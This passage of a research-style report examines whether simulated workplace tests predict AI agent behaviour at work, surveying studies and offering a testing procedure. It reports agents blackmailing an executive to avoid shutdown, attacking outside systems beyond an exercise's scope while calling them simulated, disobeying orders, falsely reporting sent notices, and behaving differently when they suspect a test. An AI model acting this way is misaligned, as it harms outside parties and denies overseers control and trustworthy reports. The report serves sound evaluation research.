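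The size of the error depends on how often the agent believes it is in a simulation, both in the test and at work. Suppose it treats a share *t* of test sessions and a share *d* of work sessions as simulated, and breaks rules in a share *s* of the sessions it treats as simulated and a share *r* of those it treats as real. The test then overstates the rate of rule-breaking at work by (*t* − *d*)(*s* − *r*). OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, a figure cited by Järviniemi and colleagues. If *d* is 0.76%, *t* is 30%, *s* is 40% and *r* is 1%, the team will measure a rate of 12.7%, when the rate at work would be about 1.3%.

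This calculation assumes that the belief causes the behaviour. If a model calls its targets simulated so that it can continue with a plan it has already chosen, a more convincing simulation may change its stated belief but not its behaviour.

### Belief as a cause and as an excuse

To test how a model's beliefs about its environment affect its actions, Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with edited evidence and simulated tool results. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When the researchers added signs that the setting was real just before the model committed to this plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. When they instead added a line stating that the model was on the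 public internet, it never continued with its original method, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that systems were real when nothing depended on its judgement. Separate copies of the model saw each tool result from the incident on its own and judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

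Järviniemi and colleagues found much the same when they replayed the Institute's incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

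They call this motivated reasoning because the bad arguments they catalogued all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers about the maintainer, Mythos 5 counted the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, though the date was correct. It occasionally counted agreement between independent sources as a sign too, though such agreement is, if anything, evidence that a setting is real. A builder can't correct this kind of reasoning by making an environment more consistent.

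An internal research model at Anthropic broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In replays from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, it backed down every time. It never did when they wrote that the setting was simulated. These results suggest that the stated belief had a large effect on this model's behaviour.

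Opus 4.7 knew that the company it attacked was real, but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged access. In replays, evidence that the company was genuine barely changed how often the model touched its system (69% without the evidence, 67% with it). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. In the invoice test, the agent's belief about its authority to approve a payment may likewise matter more than whether it thinks the money is real.

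### One hundred simulated scenarios

The Institute also wanted to know whether its incident was a one-off. In an investigation it announced in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges like the one in the incident. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so that the model seemed to be deep into a long task. Claude Opus 5 was the auditor and wrote the tool results. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

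| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs. Mythos 5 attacked most often but seldom said that its tool results were fabricated, so the table doesn't show that models attack because they think nothing is real. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, which tests agents in a simulated habitat, similarly compares two versions of Grok. Grok 4.7 called the habitat a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes and Grok 4.6 in 6 of 84, but calling it a simulation did not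 by itself make the newer model behave more safely.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish the belief that a service is simulated from the belief that tool results are fabricated, which would mean that no command runs on any system. An agent in a cybersecurity exercise might reasonably think that the organisers had built a copy of a public website for it to use. Most of the models considered this possibility in more than half of their runs, and they often called the same services real at one point and simulated at another.

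Astra was right that its tool results were fabricated, but its reasons were not always sound. Souly and colleagues describe a run in which Astra declared a 64-character hash artificial, claiming it had only 63 characters. An evaluator who fixed every fault Astra reported would spend some time on faults that didn't exist.

### Better alignment or greater awareness

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, with rates of 1% or less. They may be better aligned, but they may also have recognised what the Institute was testing. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models did so much more often. If those models hold back only when they suspect such a test, their low rates are weak evidence of what they would do unobserved.

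Some evidence suggests the improvement is real. When the newer models stopped short of an attack, they mostly said it was harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models on an evaluation it had kept out of training, and that additional alignment training reduced it. Neither finding is conclusive, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested would also give such reasons, and it might recognise Anthropic's evaluation as a test too.

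Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident suggests that the improvement is real but smaller than the Institute's figures imply. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The two sets of tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the result depends strongly on the scenario, since the same model's rate was roughly 30% in Anthropic's tests and 1% in the Institute's. The Institute's figure may be too low because the model recognized that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic's may be too high because the model believed the environment was simulated.

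A model can also score zero because it lacks ability. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but like Mythos 5, it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. It might well behave worse in an environment with fewer obstacles.

To separate alignment from awareness, researchers would have to vary only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They could adapt Anthropic's method and begin the model's reasoning with a sentence stating either that the work is ordinary or that someone is testing the model's conduct. If the rate of harmful actions stayed low in both versions, the case for better alignment would be much stronger. The model might disregard a sentence that contradicts what it sees, so researchers would also have to check whether it accepted the sentence.

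### Whether misbehaviour in a known simulation counts

Järviniemi and colleagues count harmful behaviour as evidence even when the model calls its setting simulated, because Mythos 5 also called a real maintainer simulated. Souly and colleagues add that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not anything was real, and that a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation may be an excuse. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

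An opponent can object that the same act means something different when the actor knows nothing is at stake. A clerk who approves her own payment in a practice copy of the accounting software, to see whether the software will let her, has done nothing wrong, and the act is poor evidence of what she would do with the company's money. Astra's tool results really were fabricated, and a model that correctly recognises a simulation may behave well outside one. Anthropic is cautious for this reason about how far its own simulated results extend to the real world.

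OpenAI's figure of 0.76% gives the reply some support, because it suggests that models seldom mistake reality for a simulation in ordinary work. But the cases that matter most may not be ordinary. When Anthropic replayed the period in which its research model was deciding whether the internet was real, 75% of the time the model wrongly concluded that the internet was a simulation. The task was long and difficult, and this belief allowed the model to continue. It was also a cybersecurity exercise in which some of the surroundings really were artificial, so an agent doing accounts may be much less prone to the same mistake.

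The Institute's argument strongly supports the claims that a behaviour can occur and that a model fails to follow instructions. It only weakly supports claims about rates, so Astra's 32% can't serve as an estimate of how often it would behave this way on the real internet.

The argument about instructions also depends on how clear the instructions are. The standard ones listed the networks in scope but did not say that everything else was out of bounds. Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying so, and in the ten scenarios most prone to attacks, runs reaching the most severe stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Most of the original attacks seem to have depended on the unclear boundary. The four that remained are harder to excuse, because the rule applied whether or not the targets were real.

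The invoice team could use the same approach by telling the agent that the office is a practice copy and that every approval rule applies as it does in the live system. An agent that still approves its own payment has broken a rule it was told applied, so it can't be excused for thinking the rules were suspended. But the result would not estimate how often the agent approves its own payments at work, where nobody tells it that the money is fake.

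## What comparisons of stylised, realistic and real settings have found

The most direct way to learn whether a test result transfers is to give the same model the same task in the simulation and at work. Few researchers have done this. OpenAI's forecasts for its chat models come closest, and the studies that replaced simulated customers with people did it for one part of the environment. Researchers more often give a model the same scenario at two levels of realism. Any systematic change in behaviour must then come from rewriting the scenario, but the more realistic version can still mislead because it is not real work either. Comparing a simulation with a real job that only resembles it gives the weakest evidence, because the model, the tools and the people usually all differ.

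### Blackmail in a simulated mailbox

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, the model controls an email account with access to all of a fictional company's messages. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs. This is one of the best-known findings about misbehaving agents, but it involves no comparison with a more realistic setting.

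The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Either condition alone led some models to attempt blackmail, and no model did so when both were absent. The runs show that the behaviour can occur, and they are fairly good evidence that the planned replacement and the goal conflict caused it in that mailbox.

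But the 96% figure doesn't show how often an office agent would blackmail anyone in practice, because Anthropic had deliberately removed the milder ways for the model to reach its goal, and the small mailbox put the shutdown plan and the affair close together. In an account partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real deployments of its own or other developers' models.

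In another version, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it classified the scenario as real, and in 6.5% of those in which it classified it as a test. Believing the scenario was real may not have caused the higher rate, because Anthropic did not assign that belief. The model formed it in the same reasoning that led to its decision, so something else in that reasoning could have influenced both.

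Suppose half the runs begin with bold reasoning and half with cautious reasoning. Bold runs end in blackmail 60% of the time and cautious runs 2% of the time, whether or not the model believes the scenario is real. If the model calls the scenario real in 90% of the bold runs and a test in 90% of the cautious ones, it will blackmail in 54% of the "real" runs and 8% of the "test" runs. These invented numbers almost reproduce the published split, even though the model's belief has no effect on blackmail in this example.

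Researchers have to impose a belief to measure its effect, as Anthropic later did when it replayed its 2026 incidents. The effect in those replays differed greatly between models, so the belief could have caused all, some or none of the split for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic has since described in *Teaching Claude why* how it reduced this kind of behaviour in its models. A low rate of the behaviour in the original mailbox scenario would be weak evidence by itself, because the scenario has been public since 2025 and a newer model may recognise it. Newer models have also misbehaved in other ways, as in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident.

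### The same scenarios, made more realistic

In the September 2026 realism study, Ahlqvist and colleagues compared runs with and without critique refinement, in which the target model criticises the auditor's drafts. Two language models scored the runs for concerning behaviour. With refinement, scores were higher for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lower for GPT-5.5. On a subset of 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

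The researchers then looked closely at all of these models except Gemini, whose score had changed least. Refinement had changed the scenarios similarly for all three, adding detail, delaying the first opportunity to misbehave, and removing much of the pressure and open talk of harm. Runs also became longer, and the share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6.

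The scores moved in different directions because the models have different weaknesses. For each kind of behaviour, the table shows how many of each model's roughly 149 runs scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Behaviour | Model | Ordinary scenarios | Refined scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going along with a harmful request that looks legitimate | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 19 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting work or skipping required steps in long tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 |
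| | Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 |
| Taking drastic initiative that nobody requested | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 5 |

One scenario put GPT-5.5 in charge of environmental monitoring at a power station and gave it an alert that could notify the regulator. In the ordinary version, it found that the station was under-reporting its emissions, and a director ordered it to stand down. After receiving word that another false report would go out within the hour, it disobeyed the order and sent an alert. In the refined version, nobody gave it an order, emissions stayed within the permit's limits, and the plant manager was reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left the reporting decision to management.

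Sonnet 4.6 acted as the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. It refused nine times when the instructions described the market openly and the user bluntly asked for MDMA. In the refined version, the instructions read like those for ordinary shop software, and the user asked for sellers with solid reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched the market and returned a ranked list of sellers. Only in the next turn did it write that it should have stopped at the first message.

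Some of Opus 4.8's failures would matter in any office. It told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. In another run, the refined instructions required a manager to review reports before they went to senior staff, and Opus 4.8 sent one without the review. The ordinary version had no such rule, so this failure could not have occurred there. Similarly, if a builder leaves the £5,000 rule out of the simulated accounts office to keep the test simple, they cannot find out whether an agent would ignore it.

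These paired scenarios show that the rewriting changed the models' behaviour, but not that it did so by making them feel unobserved. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that ordinary tests may understate misconduct in some models because those models suspect a test. Judging from their transcripts, a simpler explanation for much of the change is that the models faced different temptations. Longer runs also gave them more chances to go wrong. GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.42 points out of 10 on scenarios that stayed close to their purpose and by 0.43 overall, so off-topic scenarios do not fully explain its fall. But a scenario can stay on topic and still lose the moment that provokes the behaviour.

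A company choosing between two suppliers could reach a different conclusion depending on which version of the scenarios it used. On the subset of 50 ordinary scenarios, GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6, at 0.25 against 0.23. After refinement, Sonnet 4.6 was clearly worse. The comparison after refinement is imperfect because each model criticised its own scenarios, so the two were tested on different versions. In Sonnet 4.6's version of the power station scenario, a crisis built up with no manager available, and the model notified the regulator. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would have done the same in that version.

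The direction of the effect also varies between studies. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar on Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced sabotage to nearly zero. But running Gemini 3.5 Flash in its real harness raised its concern score from 0.31 to 0.41. A team therefore can't correct the misconduct rate from a stylised test by assuming that such tests always exaggerate it or always understate it.

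The scores warrant some caution because no one has checked the judges' ratings of concerning behaviour against human ratings. When the two judges rated whether Opus 4.8 had put a user's wishes above its standing instructions, one never gave a refined run more than 4 out of 10, while the other gave 17 runs 5 or more.

### A simulated vending business and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has tested agents on the same trade in a simulation and in a real shop. In its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine over a long simulated period, emailing suppliers, stocking the machine, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A formula determines how much customers buy, and they never speak to the agent. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders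 or drifted into long irrelevant exchanges, and one Claude model tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and set prices. It could also talk to customers over the company's Slack, according to Willison's piece, also titled *Project Vend*. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

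In Anthropic's account of the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. Two new agents worked alongside it, one as chief executive and the other designing merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

| Failure | In the simulation | In the real shop |
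|---|---|---|
| Losing the thread over a long period | Irrelevant exchanges, and the appeal to the FBI | The claim to be human, and overnight chats between agents about "eternal transcendence" |
| Mishandling deliveries | Misread dates and forgotten orders | Over-optimistic delivery times |
| Giving in to customers | Customers could not speak | Unwise discounts and goods below cost |
| Believing false claims | No customer could make one | Accepted an unproven claim about a staff vote, then announced an employee as the new chief executive |

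The first two rows suggest that long-running agents do lose track of their work, and that the simulation didn't create the problem. The overnight chats needed no customers, so a simulation with two agents could have revealed them. The two settings used different models and tools, so comparing them can't show whether such failures are equally common in both.

Customers pressured and deceived the agent only in the real shop, because *Vending-Bench* left out conversation with customers. Builders can add such behaviour to a simulation, and Andon Labs' later *Vending-Bench 2* includes dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. It is harder to add situations that nobody has thought of. In the shop, one employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and both Claudius and the chief executive agent were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a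 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far" and gives this variety of unexpected situations as part of its reason for running a real shop.

The shop was real, but its customers were unusual. Many were Anthropic staff who enjoyed tricking the agent, and Anthropic later gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* access to the agent to test its defences. Their success shows that the agent could fail in these ways, but not how often it would fail in an ordinary shop. The agent also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything, and people got it out of several bad situations.

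The customers also changed over time. Anthropic thinks Claudius gave fewer unwise discounts partly because the staff had grown tired of asking. The improvement between the phases therefore combines the effects of newer models, better tools, stricter instructions and customers who asked for fewer discounts. Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not run a second shop without this requirement, so the project gives little support to claims about what caused the improvement.

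After the chief executive agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the agent approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. A test that scored only discounts would have misleadingly rated this supervisor a success. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite the agent, and notes that the agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

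### Code that passes its tests and code that people accept

A simulated office usually grades work automatically, so its scores can mislead even if the environment is perfect. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this problem by keeping the work fixed and changing only who judged it. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source projects and a program tests each fix. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

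The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore adjusts each model's approval rate by dividing it by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR's averages imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

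With only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, so it is unlikely to be zero. METR also found signs that the gap was widening, since approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This evidence mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The number of fixes that passed the tests was almost the same for GPT-5 (61), Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, a difference the test scores did not show.

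An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 fixes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. Only four of those had passed the tests, and the staff thought each would need at least 15 more minutes of work. The study is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that code can pass its tests and still need more work before it is usable.

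METR's comparison shows that an automatic score can overstate how much of an agent's work is acceptable. In the invoice test, for instance, a program might confirm that £7,200 reached the supplier, while the finance manager would reject the work because the agent left no record of who had approved the payment. METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

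### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 kinds of work, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. People compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the index's launch succeeded on 2.5%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives an earlier figure for Fable 5 of 16.1%, for July 2026. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others.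 The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes in 240 projects, so the center has probably now evaluated all the projects.

Better models were only one reason for the rise. The newer agents also worked inside stronger harnesses, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work before delivery. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

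The center also built an automated judge that opened the files and assessed the work as a client might. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%, but the judge then accepted far too much of the work from two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

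In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice this. The center says that its judge still ranked the agents correctly, but the rank correlation was 0.90 rather than a perfect 1, so at least one pair was out of order or tied. The judge may be able to show which agents are much better than others, but it can't supply a rate. A test team that has checked its grader against people for one agent should check it again for the next.

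Agents also did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, which makes it harder to predict success from the size of a task. A set of simulated office tasks therefore isn't representative just because the tasks take a clerk as long as real ones do.

The projects in the index are real, but Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that such tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that agents can take over a profession. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested newer agents on tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI regularly does, including the work of gathering context. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. This is compatible with the much lower figures from the index, because Epoch scored the work against a list of requirements, and an agent could meet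 two-thirds of the requirements on every task without finishing any task to a client's satisfaction.

### The dispute over stylised tests

Stylised tests are useful for two things that real settings do badly. First, they can show that a behaviour is possible before it hurts anyone. No company could ethically threaten to replace its own agent while leaving a real executive's secrets within reach, and a natural case would come to light only after someone had been harmed. Second, they can isolate a cause. In the simulated mailbox, the researchers could remove the threat of replacement and leave the rest unchanged, whereas nobody can say which of half a dozen changes made Anthropic's shop profitable.

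Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They find three faults in both: attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and lacking a strong theory. In a famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed separately for the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs imitated those his teachers had just made.

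The criticism fits parts of the blackmail study. Anthropic wrote that the harmful behaviours came "from deliberate strategic reasoning", which is a claim about the model's internal processes as well as its behaviour. The experiments show only that models wrote threatening emails when the scenario left them few other ways to reach their goal. Without a theory of which features of a situation matter, it is also hard to predict whether a threat to the model would have the same effect in a workplace with thousands of messages and a helpful colleague in the next office.

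METR took a similar view in its *Progress Report* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents inside four AI companies. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and synthetic demonstrations, and drew instead on sources such as reported incidents and cheating in its own tasks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The report covers March to June 2026, so it predates the July incidents.

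These findings suggest that a stylised test can identify a real danger but give the wrong impression of when it will arise. A test built around an agent's wish to survive may miss the more ordinary case of an agent that cheats to complete its work. For the invoice team, an agent that approves its own payment to meet a deadline would deserve more attention than one that does so to avoid being replaced, unless the company plans to announce the replacement in the agent's mailbox.

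Much of the dispute disappears if each side claims only what its evidence supports. The critics are right that stylised tests don't show how often a behaviour occurs or what motivates it, and their warning about overinterpretation applies even to the modest claim that a behaviour can occur. A reviewer can check the finding that an agent approved a payment after its only approver failed to answer, but concluding that the agent schemes against its employer takes much more evidence than a single simulation can provide.

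## Testing a simulated workplace before relying on its results

The invoice team has built its simulated office, compared it with real work and collected some results. The company now has to decide whether to act on those results. There seems to be no standard procedure for making that decision, but a sensible one has five steps.

1. State the claim, and the decision that depends on it, before looking at the results.
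2. List the features of the office that could change the behaviour, and mark those that differ from the real office.
3. Change these features one at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.
4. Rerun a sample of the tasks in a more faithful setting, such as one with the company's own software.
5. Report the differences that remain and the likely direction of each error.

### Stating the claim and listing the features

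A testable claim specifies the agent, the behaviour and the figure that would change the company's decision. For example, a company could claim that the tested model, in the company's own harness, approves its own payments in fewer than 1% of tasks. The claim that "the agent is safe with invoices" is too vague to test. A team that writes its claim after reading the runs may choose one that the runs happen to support. For *Propensity Inference*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute registered their three main questions in advance.

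Each feature on the list needs a few specific settings. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a study of misbehaving agents, varies five features this way. The stakes range from small fines to deaths. When the agent calls a tool it shouldn't use, the environment may block the call, allow it with a strong warning, or return only a mild objection. In the invoice test, the stakes could be a late fee or a halted delivery, and the accounting software could block a self-approval, warn about it, or accept it without warning. The study's standard setting has the highest stakes, so it would need adjusting for a company whose agent mostly risks late fees.

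The team needn't experiment with features it can simply copy. If the real software blocks self-approvals, the replica should block them too.

### Changing one feature at a time

Every run can start from the same saved copy of the simulated office, so the team can add a deadline, change nothing else and attribute any systematic difference in the results to the deadline. Testing five features this way takes six groups of runs, one for the original office and one for each change. If 600 runs are split evenly, each comparison is between two groups of 100.

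The team learns more from its 600 runs if it sets all five features at random in each run. About 300 runs will then have a deadline and 300 won't, and the team can use the same 600 runs to compare the other four features. *Propensity Inference* used this design for 12 features in 11 environments, with 23 models and almost 629,000 runs. However, a feature's average effect can hide its dependence on another feature. If a deadline matters only when the manager is silent, the team has to compare runs by both features at once to see that.

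In *Propensity Inference*, some of the largest effects on whether models misbehaved came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, or instructing it to avoid actions people would disapprove of or to act independently. When the test included more irrelevant filler material, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. Adding hundreds of old emails to make a simulated workplace more realistic could therefore change which of two developers' models looks safer. The study covers models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may respond differently.

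The researchers measured effects as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a 33% chance to 50%, but a 0.1% chance to only about 0.2%. Misbehaviour is usually much more common in a stylised test than at work. If a deadline raises self-approvals from 33% to 50% in the test, the company would do better to guess that it doubles the odds at work than that it adds 17 percentage points, though this still assumes that the effect carries over.

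### Common threats

The table lists common flaws that a reviewer should look for, with their usual effect on the measured rate of misbehaviour, and on capability where that matters more.

| Threat | Usual direction of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leading instructions | Misbehaviour too high | Remove the wording, or put the same conflict in a harmless story |
| A temptation placed too conveniently | Misbehaviour too high | Make the agent find the opportunity, and count the runs in which it does |
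| No legitimate way to object | Misbehaviour too high | Add a deputy, a way to put the payment on hold, and time to wait |
| An unfamiliar harness | Capability too low; misbehaviour either way | Rerun some tasks in the company's harness |
| Grader error | Either way; often too high if the behaviour is rare | Have people read every flagged run and a random sample of the rest |
| Scenarios selected because they produced misbehaviour | Misbehaviour too high | Repeat them with fresh runs, then write new scenarios without looking at results |
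| Discarded runs in which the model suspected a test | Too high if suspicion made the agent careful; too low if it took liberties | Report the rate with and without those runs |
| Training on similar simulated offices | Capability too high; misbehaviour either way | Test in a private office built differently |

These directions are only tendencies. For example, an unfamiliar harness can lower the rate by stopping an agent from finding the loose permission, or raise it by making the proper approval form so hard to use that the agent goes around it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a plausible overall figure is weak evidence that the individual errors are small.

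### Scenarios that lead the agent

Summerfield and colleagues criticise tests that tell a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then count it as scheming when it does. They suggest testing the same kind of contradiction in a different scenario. For example, testers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, the shutdown result may only show how it handles contradictory instructions. The invoice team could run the same check by replacing the payment rule with a choice between two couriers.

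A simulated user can also give the agent unintended cues. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but was responding to his trainer's breathing. Similarly, an auditor that has been told the purpose of the test may keep steering the conversation back to the approval button. To check for this, the team can hide the purpose from the auditor and see whether the rate falls.

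*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models in 35 scenarios, reports near-zero misbehaviour when both the threat and the opportunity are absent, and concludes that such misbehaviour doesn't occur spontaneously. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent without an opportunity has little chance to misbehave. It would be more informative to keep the loose permission that creates the opportunity and remove only the pressure. If the agent still approves its own payments when it has no deadline and its manager is available, then deadline pressure isn't the main cause.

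To check whether an agent can pass the test honestly, the team can write a simple script that asks the manager, waits, tries the deputy and puts the payment on hold. If the script fails, an honest agent would probably fail too.

### Scenarios selected because they worked

*Propensity Inference* typically found no misbehaviour in the first versions of its environments, so it changed them until some appeared. The paper warns that this can create effects out of nothing.

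Suppose the invoice team writes 20 versions of the deadline scenario and runs each one 20 times, and that the agent's true rate of self-approval is 5% in all of them. There is about a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more self-approvals, a rate of 15% or higher. The team keeps that version, reruns it without the deadline, and finds a rate close to 5%. It concludes that the deadline tripled the rate, although the deadline had no effect.

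Fresh runs of the chosen version would expose this error, because its rate would fall back towards 5% with the deadline still in place. They wouldn't help if the version really is unusually provocative, because the high rate would be real but unrepresentative. *Propensity Inference* reduced the problem by testing each change on randomly chosen models and settings of the 12 features, so the researchers weren't tuning the environments to one expected result. They say this improves construct validity but doesn't affect ecological validity, because the environments were still built to produce misbehaviour.

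### Errors in grading

Grader errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. For example, if an agent approves its own payments in 0.3% of tasks, a grader that catches 90% of these self-approvals and wrongly flags 1% of other runs will flag about 1.3% of all runs. Almost four in five of those flags will be false. A person who reads every flagged run can remove the false ones fairly easily, but finding the cases the grader missed also requires reading a sample of unflagged runs.

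A grader that never flags anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 99.7% of these runs, so simple agreement with human ratings would not reveal the problem. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 when a score decides whether to deploy an agent. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that it surveyed, 26 reported no such statistic. The papers were not a random sample, so the proportion may differ across the field.

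An error that differs between groups is worse than a constant one because it can reverse a comparison. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a study of how training affects misbehaviour, an earlier grader flagged about twice as many simulated murders as it should have, and the size of the error varied between groups of runs. The study also reports no overall rate if any call to the grading model fails. Counting failed calls as clean runs would make an agent look safer.

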